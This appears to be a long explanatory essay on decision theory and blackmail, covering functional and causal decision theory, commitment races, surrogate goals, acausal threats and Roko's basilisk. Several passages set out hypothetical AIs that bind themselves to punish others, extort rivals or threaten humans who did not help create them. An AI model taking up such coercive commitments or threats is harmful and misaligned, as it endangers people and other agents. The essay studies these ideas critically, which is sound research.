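
| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who get the letter | 10,000 | 9 |
| Total loss | $10,000,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss per letter received | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares judge by the average per person. They claim functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, but they admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz would rather compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, which means comparing the averages per letter. He concedes that he can't prove his test is better, but says Yudkowsky and Soares have no independent argument for theirs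 either.

In the comments on MacAskill's post, the researcher Abram Demski defended a version of their test, arguing that policies should be judged by the probabilities that held before the agent learned anything, and that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. MacAskill had objected that you would then order an avocado sandwich because you used to expect to prefer avocado, even after finding that you prefer hummus. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you learn, so the best policy all along was to order whichever you turn out to like. Refusing blackmail is different because how you respond to the evidence, here the threat, also affects whether it appears.

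MacAskill suggests that both sides can be right, because evaluating an act is different from evaluating a person. A causal decision theorist can hold that paying is the right act and that the best sort of person to be is one who wouldn't pay. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, similarly argues that a disposition can be beneficial without being rational to act on. These judgments are consistent, but nobody can follow both as advice, because the best sort of person would refuse to pay when blackmailed, which on this view is the wrong act.

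Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of refusing by changing what the agent wants. A person too proud to give in can refuse blackmail and still be a causal decision theorist, because she prefers ruin to submitting. In Mechanical Blackmail, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. The commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. A proud person would also refuse in cases that don't meet the condition for refusing, such as when a blackmailer threatens everybody and refusing gains nothing.

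*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that people should stop calling the refusal a rational act and treat it as keeping a promise to oneself. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing, so a person can commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. If the letter comes, she refuses out of loyalty to her earlier self, although paying would be better for her at that point. The post acknowledges that whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is an empirical question. The proposal helps someone less if she first hears of it after receiving the letter, because the blackmailer has already predicted what she will do.

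The dispute makes little practical difference to a person who can still choose a policy that threateners will detect, and both sides can accept the answer given by comparing *Reh* with *Yd*. But for someone who already has the letter and made no commitment, the two measures of success give opposite answers. *Pragmatic FDT* says, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doubts that the word "rational" can settle which side is correct.

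### A letter about termites

In XOR Blackmail, another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the sender doesn't threaten to do anything. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the owner would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't pay. ("XOR" stands for "exclusive or", meaning exactly one of the two.) The letter explains all this. Assume that the predictions are perfect.

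| Owner's policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

The owner's policy affects when she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, an owner who refuses to pay loses $10,000 on average, while one who pays loses $10,990.

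Someone who follows *evidential decision theory* would still pay, because the theory is to choose the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. Once the letter has arrived, the owner could infer that her house is free of termites if she learned that she will pay, and that it is infested if she learned that she will refuse. She prefers the first news, so she pays. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, knowing herself perfectly wouldn't help, because she would pay even if she already knew that she was going to.

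The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending this kind of "managing the news". *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) agrees, but argues that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box. The termite letter is a better example because causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

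The causal and functional decision theorists refuse to pay for different reasons. The causal decision theorist refuses because paying can't affect whether her house already has termites. If she has termites and is asked what would have happened if she had paid, she says that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The functional decision theorist says that the letter would never have come, but the termites would still have been there.

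| Theory | Mechanical Blackmail | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Refuses |
| Evidential | Pays | Pays |
| Functional | Refuses if the blackmailer predicts well enough | Refuses |

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, claim that causal and evidential decision theory each face counterexamples and that functional decision theory solves both sets. The two letters illustrate this claim but don't support it equally well, because causal decision theorists agree that paying the termite letter is a mistake but regard paying in Mechanical Blackmail as correct.

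An evidential decision theorist who chose her policy before any letter arrived would refuse to pay in the termite letter case, because her choice of policy would give her no evidence about the house. She would also refuse in Mechanical Blackmail if the blackmailer predicted well enough. Choosing a policy in advance therefore corrects her decision in both cases, while a causal decision theorist decides correctly in the termite case without doing so.

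Yudkowsky dislikes the name "XOR Blackmail" because, according to the LessWrong entry *Termite dilemma*, the problem isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. His objection is consistent with most of the accounts discussed earlier. The sender didn't put the termites there and won't add any if the owner refuses, so she isn't proposing to make the owner worse off than any plausible default. In Armstrong's game tree, she would have no threat to carry out.

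The refusal test gives the opposite result if we apply it literally, since the owner does better by being known to refuse. But people also do better if sellers of worthless lucky charms know they will refuse and don't visit them. The test would count every swindle as blackmail if it didn't also require a threat of harm. The termite letter is closer to a swindle, though an unusual one, because everything in it is true. An owner who refuses gets the letter only if she has termites, so for her it is a free and perfectly reliable inspection.

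## Whether the threatener can commit as firmly as the target can refuse

The rule for when to refuse takes *R*, the chance that a known refuser receives a threat, as given. But the threatener decides whom to threaten, and refusing gives no protection from one who has committed to threatening everybody. Advocates of refusal say that he has no reason to do this, since threatening a refuser can only leave him worse off. The objection is that he has the same reason to commit to threatening as the target has to commit to refusing.

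DiGiovanni asks why someone with a firm policy should expect the other side to adapt to it. A person who insists on a fair share doesn't adjust the demand to suit the other party, because the other party would exploit that. But the other party can reason the same way and insist on more than a fair share, expecting many people to accept it. If a threatener should give up on seeing that his target will never yield, then by the same reasoning a target should yield on seeing that the threatener will never give up.

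To illustrate, suppose the Baron and the Countess still have the device that lowers each of their payoffs by 100, and that they settle on 3 each if he makes no threat. He can threaten her regardless of what he predicts, or only if he predicts that she will yield. The table gives his payoff first.

| Baron's policy | She always yields | She always refuses | She yields only to a Baron who threatens regardless |
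|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens regardless | 5, 0 | −100, −100 | 5, 0 |
| Threatens only predicted yielders | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

There is an equilibrium without blackmail, in which the Baron threatens his target only if he predicts she will yield, and she always refuses. Threatening her anyway would lower his payoff from 3 to −100, and she can't get more than 3. There are also equilibria with blackmail, in which he threatens her whatever he predicts, and she either always yields or yields only to a Baron who does this. Refusing would then lower her payoff from 0 to −100, and he already gets the most he can.

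The policy in the last column gives her at least as much as either of her other policies, whatever the Baron does. But if he knows that she will follow it, he gets 5 by threatening regardless and only 3 by being selective, so her flexibility gives him a reason to threaten regardless. She can avoid this by always refusing, but only if he chooses his policy based on hers. Similarly, he gains by threatening regardless if she adapts to him, but loses 100 if she doesn't.

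Even a small chance that the other is stubborn is enough to make the Baron or the Countess back down. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the Countess always refuses, and that otherwise she is flexible. By the earlier calculation for random yielding, the Baron gains by threatening regardless only if *p* is below 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of Barons threaten regardless, while the rest adapt to her. A flexible Countess gets 0 from both kinds. One who always refuses gets 3(1 − *f*) − 100*f*, which is better only if *f* is below 3/103, or about 2.9 per cent.

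Updateless agents have the same problem. If both avoid using any information that would weaken their bargaining position, including what the other demands, DiGiovanni says they are basically playing simultaneous Chicken again. Each has a reason to drive straight to the extent that it expected, before learning anything, that the other would swerve, and the two may have started with different expectations.

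If the two agents reasoned identically, each could assume that its own restraint implied the other's. DiGiovanni doubts this will be common. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. Experience will not necessarily make them reason alike either, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponents an agent has met.

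One forum writer guessed that two perfect reasoners would see that the abstract problem favours neither of them and would compromise. If only one could blackmail the other, it would make half the threats it could, and the other would give in to all of them. The writer disliked this result but saw no alternative.

### Commitment races

If the side that can't be moved wins, each side has a reason to become immovable before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with "consequentialists", who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, including threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins.

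Here, committing "first" means committing before discovering the other agent's commitment, regardless of which commitment was made earlier in time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* had already argued that whoever commits first wins, because once the Baron has announced his commitment, it is too late for the Countess to make hers. Another replied that neither commits first, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do and others can only find out later. On that view, the Baron can't pre-empt a Countess whose code makes her refuse. But the same reasoning applies to a Baron whose code makes him threaten everybody.

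An agent can therefore gain by not finding things out. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of the book, retells Schelling's story of two people who are far apart and have to meet to collect a prize. One of them has a radio that can transmit but not receive, so he sits on a hill while the other hikes for two days over rocks and streams to reach him. The traveller later learns that the man on the hill broke the radio on purpose.

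Breaking your radio so that you can't hear an opponent's messages isn't enough if you can work out the opponent's behaviour by thinking. Even a little thought about their incentives may tell you that they will be stubborn, which will tempt you to adapt. It is therefore safest to commit before you have thought very hard. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents whose thoughts others can observe are under constant pressure to do it quickly. They would all do better if everyone learned more first, but each of them gains by committing early.

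*The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One might count any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could get.

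Suppose two AIs have 20 units of something to share, and one can use no more than 10. Nash's solution gives them 10 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 6.7 to the one with the limit and about 13.3 to the other. If each AI has adopted the standard that suits it better, each will regard the other's idea of a fair demand as bullying. They could go to war when they meet many years later, although both only wanted to deter bullies.

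An obvious objection is that an AI clever enough to do much damage would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that AIs would be under pressure to commit before they are that clever. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly things would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. He thinks commitment races might be a big problem.

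*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI), arguing that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal might stop a slight conflict between commitments from escalating into a disaster after both sides have raced.

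Another suggestion is that each agent should design its decision procedure so that others do best by visibly adopting the policy it considers fair. This removes the reward for being stubborn, at least when dealing with that agent. But two agents designed this way could still disagree about what is fair.

### Rocks and boulders

Yudkowsky argues that the refuser has the stronger position. He starts from the premise that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, since it could behave like one. If the Countess were a rock that always defected, the Baron would have no reason to threaten her with the device, because no threat could make her cooperate. He makes threats only because he predicts that she will respond to them. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that leave both sides better off, but not from being able to respond to threats.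 He allows an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* takes up this exception with a threatener who destroys the occasional rock to keep his other victims obedient. He announces that he is also a rock, one that always plays the aggressive move, and asks whether his target will get them both blown up or be sensible and give in. Against him, a rock that always cooperates gets 0 and a rock that always defects gets −100. So if the Countess should do at least as well as a rock, it now seems that she should yield.

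The writer who extended Yudkowsky's random acceptance of unfair offers to threats replies that it matters where the rock came from. A natural boulder rolling towards your car is like Nesov's landslide, so you should swerve. But if someone has turned himself into a boulder because he expected drivers to swerve, he is making a threat, and you should respond as you would to any other threat. It doesn't matter whether he had you in mind or just drivers in general.

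On this view, a threatener gains nothing by rewriting himself so that he can't back down, or by sending someone else in his place. One participant in the discussion observed that companies often have complaints turned away by customer service staff who have no authority to discuss terms. Schelling had made a similar point about businesses that hire debt collectors and so never have to hear the debtors' pleas. The reply was that you should respond to the agent who sent the boulder and hopes to benefit from it.

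This gives threateners a reason to pass themselves off as natural boulders. The strength of that reason depends on how much they lose if the disguise fails. A Baron who turns himself into a rock loses 100 if the Countess sees through him, so he can't risk being caught often. Alice loses only $500 if Bob sees through her, so she can risk being caught much more often. The Countess also loses 100 each time she mistakes a natural boulder for a threat, so she should refuse only when she is almost sure that she faces a threat.

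Natural boulders are also hard to identify. DiGiovanni quotes Udell's argument that a bot can win a commitment race against Yudkowsky only if it modifies itself for the wrong reason, before it understands why doing so would help. Because such a bot wins "by accident", it seems to count as a natural boulder, in which case the refuser should give way to it. The agents with the best claim to be natural boulders would then be those that committed themselves with the least thought. If they prosper because others give way, they may soon become more common, as with the poisonous frogs.

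Someone in the discussion of boulders asked for a formal version of the decision theory that could be used to derive these verdicts. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem, and another claimed that every decision theory, including this one, can be irrational in some problems. Without a formal version, "made to exploit people who yield" only informally describes a causal history, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it fits a particular threatener.

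### Possible advantages for either side

*Assure and Threaten* (1994), by the philosopher David Gauthier, proposes a principle that favours the target. Suppose you do me a favour because I promised to return it. I would now do better to break my word, but even if I keep it, I am better off than if I had never promised, because then you wouldn't have helped me. If I threaten you and you defy me, carrying out the threat leaves me worse off than if I had never made it. Gauthier held that it is rational to continue with a plan only if one can expect to do better than one would have done without it, so a rational agent will keep its assurances but not carry out threats that have failed.

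Gauthier's principle separates the Baron's promise from his threat. If he promises to copy the Countess's move and she cooperates, keeping the promise gets him 3, which is less than the 5 he could get by defecting but more than the 1 he would have got without a promise. If he threatens to use the device and she defies him, using it gets him −100. She can refuse a Baron who follows the principle without committing to anything, because she knows he will drop the threat.

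But the principle applies to her as well. Suppose she adopts a policy of refusing in order to deter threats, then meets a Baron who threatens regardless. Keeping to the policy gets her −100, while without it she would have yielded and got 0, so by Gauthier's standard she should give in. The principle protects targets only from threateners who accept it, so it is no defence against a rock. A threatener with many victims could also claim that one costly failure is part of a plan that has left him better off overall.

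Armstrong treated the number of victims as central when he compared extortion with brinksmanship. He imagined an extortionist with twenty targets. If one of them resists, he can carry out his threat and so convince the other nineteen that he is serious, so he may even want someone to resist. Knowing in advance that a particular target will never yield needn't stop him, because he would be hurting her to influence the others.

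| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | Nobody else to impress, as between the Cold War superpowers; the outcome depends on the individuals | The threatener can make an example of a refuser, so resisting is hard |
| Many threateners | The target can make an example of a threatener, like a government that doesn't negotiate with terrorists | Several stable patterns are possible, and it is hard to predict which will arise |

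The argument is strongest when threats are cheap to carry out. Suppose the holder of the love letters has twenty such sets. If he publishes one at a cost of £10 and the other nineteen targets then pay £40 each, he gains £750. If the Baron had twenty Countesses, destroying one deal would cost him 100 and bring in only 5 from each of the others, a net loss of 5. Honest bargains with all twenty would earn him 60. He would need at least 53 Countesses before making an example of one earned him more than bargaining honestly with them all.

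An audience has the opposite effect on someone who threatens to wreck a deal. If he gets a reputation for doing that, people will take their business elsewhere, whereas a blackmailer's victims can't. A commenter asked about a giant retailer that buys only from suppliers who accept very low prices. Armstrong thought this was closer to extortion, because a supplier with only one possible buyer can't afford to walk away. Another commenter pointed out that a single victim can be the audience if the blackmailer has several compromising photographs and releases one.

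Making an example of a target who refuses only works if some of the people watching will yield. Targets therefore share an interest in refusing, which might give them an advantage. If the Baron can't tell which Countesses always refuse, a few of them can protect all the rest. But the holder of the letters loses so little from a refusal that most of his targets would have to refuse to deter him.

Each target would prefer that others do the refusing. If the targets reason alike, functional decision theory may help, since each can then treat her own decision as settling what the rest do. But a threatener who can recognise the refusers will threaten only the others, so the refusers will protect only themselves. Threateners might also reason alike, and if they were known as a group to follow through, all of them would collect more.

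DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. A wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, so making one is less risky, and evolution tends to favour a liking for symmetrical ideas of fairness. But minds can differ greatly, and an agent that has little to lose from conflict, or is very confident that others will back down, may think an aggressive demand is worth the risk.

### Making failed threats less destructive

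Another approach tries to limit the harm if a threat fails. Baumann has suggested that a potential target adopt a *surrogate goal*, a new and otherwise pointless aim, and respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against what it already cares about. In his example, the aim is to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size.

Suppose Bob changes his values so that he would mind the existence of such a platinum sphere as much as losing his $10,000. Alice can now threaten to make one instead of threatening to press her button. If Bob yields, he still pays her $1,000. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, a platinum sphere exists, but Bob keeps his money and has lost nothing by his original values.

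This works only if Alice finds threatening to make the sphere at least as useful as threatening the money. If the sphere is harder to make than the button is to press, or if she suspects that Bob doesn't really mind the sphere, she will go back to threatening to press the button. If the sphere is much easier to make, she may make threats that she wouldn't have made before. And if she wants to ruin Bob for its own sake, making a sphere won't satisfy her.

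Oesterheld and Conitzer developed a more general idea, the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been, however the original game would have turned out. Nobody has to predict who would have yielded. DiGiovanni calls it the closest candidate he knows of for a way more capable agents could solve bargaining problems, though he adds that it is "not a slam dunk".

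For example, the Baron and the Countess could send representatives to play for them, and replace the device with a firework that makes each of them lose only 1. They instruct the representatives to choose as if the loss were still 100. The representatives will then make the same threats and refusals as before, and the Baron will still get 5 whenever the Countess would have yielded. The only difference is that if he threatens regardless and she always refuses, they lose 1 each instead of 100.

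Both sides are tempted to take more risks when a failed threat does little harm. If the Baron's representative considered the true loss from failure, threatening regardless would be worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting a determined refuser was below 1/3, rather than below 2/105. The Countess's representative would do better to refuse unless more than 3/4 of Barons were immovable, rather than more than 3/103. There would be many more fireworks, and the Baron might end up with less than he would have got if the Countess had feared the bomb.

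DiGiovanni raises this problem for a related proposal of Yudkowsky's, in which two parties who disagree about fairness move step by step to offers that are worse for both until they meet. He imagines an AI called Clippy that is confident its opponent, Friendly, will back down if serious conflict is a danger. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the danger has gone and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose.

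The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AIs might make commitments credible by using subagents bound to instructions others can audit. The Countess could then check that the Baron's representative treats the firework as if it were a bomb. She would find it harder to check that he would have sent the same representative if the bomb had been real.

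## Threats between parties who never communicate

Auditing a representative's instructions or making an example of a refuser requires some contact between the parties, but acausal trade may involve none. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they might have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. An acausal threat has the same structure, with harm in place of the benefit.

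Suppose Alice and Bob live in parts of the universe that no signal will ever connect. Bob values forests wherever they are, and Alice values statues in the same way. The payoffs are the same as in the button example. Alice can spend $500 to burn down a forest near her, which Bob would mind as much as losing $10,000. Bob can spend $1,000 on a statue near him, which would be worth $1,000 to Alice. If Alice is a threatener, she burns the forest unless she predicts that Bob will put up the statue. If she is a trader, she spends $500 planting a new forest, worth $10,000 to Bob, if she predicts that he will put up the statue. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that people often give to charities in countries they don't visit, so it isn't strange for Bob to care about a forest he will never see.

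Alice never contacts Bob, so he learns of her threat only if he works out that someone like her probably exists, what she wants, and what she would do to get it. She also can't show him that she means it. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a threatener can often prove commitment by carrying out part of a threat, but that this doesn't work for threats that can only be carried out long after the conflict is over. Nothing that happens to the forest can affect Bob, so burning it can't change what he does.

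### The next room and the next universe

Armstrong (2019), in *“Fully” acausal trade*, compared two ways of playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. You will interact with a copy in the next room after you have both decided, but never with a copy in another universe. Armstrong called only the second case "fully" acausal, because his method for breaking acausal trade worked only there. One commenter thought the first case mostly wasn't acausal, since later dealings would dominate the decision. Kokotajlo suggested calling it "pre-causal", because the underlying phenomenon seemed to him the same in both cases.

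The difference matters a good deal for threats. Two AIs that bind themselves before they meet are in the next-room case, and each may later have ordinary reasons to protect its reputation, while Alice has no such reasons.

The case that made people worry about acausal threats came from a LessWrong user called Roko, who in July 2010 imagined a powerful future AI that would punish people who had foreseen it and not helped to create it. The AI would not need to send them a message, because anyone who understood its reasoning well enough would know what it would do. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant this as an objection to a goal that Yudkowsky had proposed for AI, and other users broadly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which drew far more attention to it.

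| Case | How the threatener learns what the target did | What it can gain by carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Love letters | Sees it | A reputation with later targets |
| Next room | Sees it when they meet | A reputation in later dealings |
| Roko's AI | May find records of it | Nothing, since it already exists |
| Alice and Bob | Can only predict it | Nothing |

### Acting after the decision

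Roko's critics objected that once the AI existed, it would see punishing people for their past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014. Punishing someone now can't improve what happened earlier, so an Alice who follows causal decision theory never burns the forest. But he didn't think this settled the matter, because the same reasoning leads both players to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a result many decision theorists are unhappy with.

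It would also rule out acausal trade, because an Alice who reasons causally wouldn't plant a forest either. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* considers the objection that an agent could always back out at the last moment, and replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this. If that reply makes Alice's promise believable, it also makes her threat believable.

Yudkowsky's next obstacle is bluffing. The best result for a threatener is that the target believes the threat and yields, while the threatener never spends anything on carrying it out. Let *y*₁ be the chance that the target yields to someone who really would act, and *y*₀ the chance that the target yields to a bluffer. With *d* for the value of the demand and *c* for the cost of carrying out the threat, as before, being ready to act is better than bluffing only if

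*y*₁*d* − (1 − *y*₁)*c* > *y*₀*d*.

If targets can't tell a real threat from a bluff, *y*₁ equals *y*₀, and bluffing is better unless everybody yields. A commenter on a later post asked whether an AI might punish people anyway if this made cooperation slightly more likely. It might, if the increase were large enough to outweigh what the AI loses by punishing, but the increase depends on people being able to tell a real threat from a bluff.

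A trader has the same temptation, since Alice would like Bob to put up the statue without her having to plant anything. Keeping her promise reduces her payoff by *c* whenever he does his part, so it beats cheating only if *y*₁(*d* − *c*) is more than *y*₀*d*. If one Bob in five would build a statue even for an Alice who would never act, a sincere threat is better than a bluff when it gets more than about 47 per cent of Bobs to build, and an honest promise is better than a false one when it gets more than 40 per cent. If half of them would, the threshold for the threat rises to 67 per cent, and an honest promise can't beat a false one. When people are credulous, lack of verification is therefore at least as much of a problem for trade as for threats, because an honest trader has to keep her promise each time she succeeds.

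Yudkowsky saw one difference between cooperation and blackmail. Two AIs that badly want to cooperate might work hard to learn enough about each other to rule out cheating. He asked why a blackmail target would make the same effort, when it would only give the blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat.

### Refusing to look closely

When Yudkowsky first responded to Roko in 2010, he said people should not think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a reason to carry out their threats. If Bob has no detailed picture of Alice, his decision about the statue can't depend on whether she would really burn the forest, so she gains nothing by being willing to burn it. Yudkowsky also thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which everyone accepts mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignores acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally.

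Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, argues that humans can hardly make a specific, conditional deal with an AI, because that would mean simulating it in great detail, which takes an enormous brain. Vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count. Raemon wrote the post because LessWrong's moderators hear from a frightened new user about once a month. In Raemon's experience, no explanation satisfies these people for long, and looking for a better one tends to keep the anxiety going. Raemon also argues that if thinking about such threats is risky, one shouldn't do it, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. The post recommends sleep, exercise and friends, and a therapist or psychiatrist if the worry persists.

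A target may even benefit from being unable to understand the threatener. Baumann reports an argument that humans have an advantage over an advanced AI that can predict them perfectly but is opaque to them. The AI can see that a person is committed to refusing, while the person can't see whether the AI is committed to anything.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a downvoted LessWrong post from April 2026, objects that the target only has to understand the short piece of reasoning that leads to the threat, not model the whole of a superintelligent mind. But a bluffer can go through the same reasoning as a sincere threatener and then ignore the result. To tell them apart, the target needs to know the details that the simple model leaves out.

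A commenter on Raemon's post raised a more serious limitation. The commenter agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that advanced AIs might be able to model each other well enough for it to work between them. Such AIs would also lose more than humans by refusing to think about each other. If Bob never thinks about Alice, he is safe from her threats, but if she is a trader, he misses the chance to get a forest worth $10,000 in exchange for a statue that costs $1,000. Humans can't make such deals anyway, so they lose nothing by ignoring distant agents.

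### Rival demands

In the discussion of *Is acausal extortion possible*, one poster worried that an alien might threaten him from another branch of the universe. A participant replied that the poster didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. The poster conceded that one alien might want him to order chocolate ice cream and another vanilla, but thought this made things worse, since he would be punished either way. That doesn't follow if the aliens care about results, because they would have no reason to carry out a threat that can't influence what he does.

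The poster had a better reply, taken from LessWrong's account of trade. An agent that can't be sure which partners exist can weight them by probability and do more for the likelier ones. The same method works for threats. Suppose there is a probability *p* that someone will burn a forest unless Bob puts up a statue, and a probability *q* that someone will burn one if he does. Building the statue is worth $1,000 to him only if

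(*p* − *q*) × $10,000 > $1,000,

so *p* has to exceed *q* by more than ten percentage points. Opposed demands cancel out only if they are about equally likely, and Bob may have no way to estimate either.

If this argument works, it also rules out trade with particular strangers. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes a hypothetical historian who discovers that a lost civilisation cared about having apples in certain places, and would give to charity to reward people who put them there. The historian leaves an apple in case the civilisation has descendants who still honour the bargain. Commenters answered that for each such partner there could be any number of rivals who want something different, including some who want no apples in that spot.

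The 2026 post suggests that rival threateners could avoid this problem by coordinating, since acausal reasoning is supposed to help agents coordinate. Perhaps they could, but if coordination is that easy, their targets could also coordinate to refuse.

Facing many threateners is different from facing many traders, even when the threateners' demands don't conflict. If many traders want Bob's statue, he can accept the best offer and lose nothing by ignoring the rest, but if he yields to one threatener, the others can still burn their forests. Baumann considers "threat auctions", in which extortionists outbid each other with ever larger threats against the same target, who can't satisfy them all. He tentatively thinks that these don't work well, because the target loses more by giving in as the threats multiply, which makes a policy of never giving in more attractive.

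### Extortionists among their own kind

Baumann also argues from the similarity between agents. If Alice reasons acausally, she may take her own decision to extort as a sign that agents like her will extort her. That gives her a reason not to extort, unless she is confident that she will only ever be the threatener. If she is updateless, she may still have that reason even when she is confident, because before she knew her position she was as likely to be a target as a threatener.

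Suppose nine targets in ten yield, and threateners always carry out their threats against those who refuse. A threat then brings the threatener an average of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $500 = $850, and costs the target 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,900. If Alice is equally likely to be the threatener or the target, and everyone like her makes the same choice, a policy of extortion loses her $525 on average. She would profit from it only if her chance of being the threatener were more than 69 per cent. At equal odds, if only half of the agents who might threaten her would choose as she does, the policy still loses her $50 on average.

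Unlike the other arguments, this one supports trade. When Alice plants a forest in return for a statue, she gains $500 and Bob gains $9,000, so whichever position she ends up in, she should want agents like her to trade. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that in a large enough universe, taking distant agents' values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. For this to work, Bob only needs to believe that many agents decide much as he does, and he doesn't have to model any particular Alice. A threat can't work this way, because the threatener has to make the harm depend on what a particular target does.

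The weak point is the assumption that the parties' decisions are correlated. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a guide to this kind of cooperation, acknowledges that nobody has clearly formalised how functional decision theory applies to agents who are similar but not identical. An agent with strange values or unusual power might think that its decision to extort is only weak evidence of what others will decide.

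### Norms instead of bargains

*Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) argues that people have worried too much about deals between pairs of agents. In the usual story, two civilisations simulate each other, so each simulation contains a further simulation of the civilisation running it. Critch argues that writing proofs about each other takes much less computation, because a proof can refer to itself without an endless regress.

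Critch's example is Payor's Lemma, a short result in logic. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows some norm, and suppose that everyone will follow it if they can prove the claim "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true." If *x* is provable, then so is this claim, because it is weaker than *x*, and so, by the supposition, *x* is true. This argument proves the claim, so the supposition applies again and everyone follows the norm. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people reflect on what anyone reflecting in the same way would support.

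Critch expects agents throughout the universe to converge on norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting others' consent before entering their territory. They could also refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with embargoes. If most agents adopted a norm against extortion, Alice would find few targets. But the lemma doesn't require *x* to be a pleasant norm. For example, *x* could be the norm that weak agents yield to strong ones. The lemma only shows what happens once everyone has adopted the rule for a particular *x*, and weak agents have little reason to adopt it for this *x* unless they already expect to suffer for refusing. Critch also doubts that AIs would automatically discover and obey such norms.

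Commenters on his post also doubted that simulations are never worth running. One thought that agents would probably run some, and pointed out that causal decision theorists act differently if they might be in a simulation. If Bob is a causal decision theorist and thinks he might be Alice's simulation of him, he has an ordinary causal reason to take her threat seriously.

### Whether one would want to be predicted

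One difference between threats and trade holds in all these comparisons. If Alice is a trader, Bob gains when she thinks about him and predicts what he will do, because otherwise she won't plant a forest. If she is a threatener, he would be better off if she had never thought about him. This is close to the refusal test, but it depends on whether Bob wants to be predicted at all, rather than whether he wants to be known for refusing.

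Its default is the world in which the other agent never considered you, an obvious choice for strangers who have never affected each other. But it doesn't protect Bob from hard bargains. If Alice will plant a forest only in return for statues that cost him $9,900, he is still $100 better off than if she had never heard of him. It also counts her as a trader if she burns forests for fuel and would stop in return for a statue, just as the refusal test counted the neighbour who loves loud music.

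Bob can use the difference between a trade and a threat only if he and Alice can each predict the other. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* observed that if the distant partner will do their part whatever you do, you may as well keep the apple. Alice's prediction must depend on what Bob will choose, and he must know enough about her to see that it does. He also has to distinguish traders from threateners before he looks closely at either, and with only a rough idea of what Alice wants, he may not know whether she would plant forests or burn them. In 2010, Yudkowsky proposed leaving any worthwhile trades to a future AI that people could trust, which could also cancel out whatever blackmailers had gained, but that AI would then have to tell traders from threateners.

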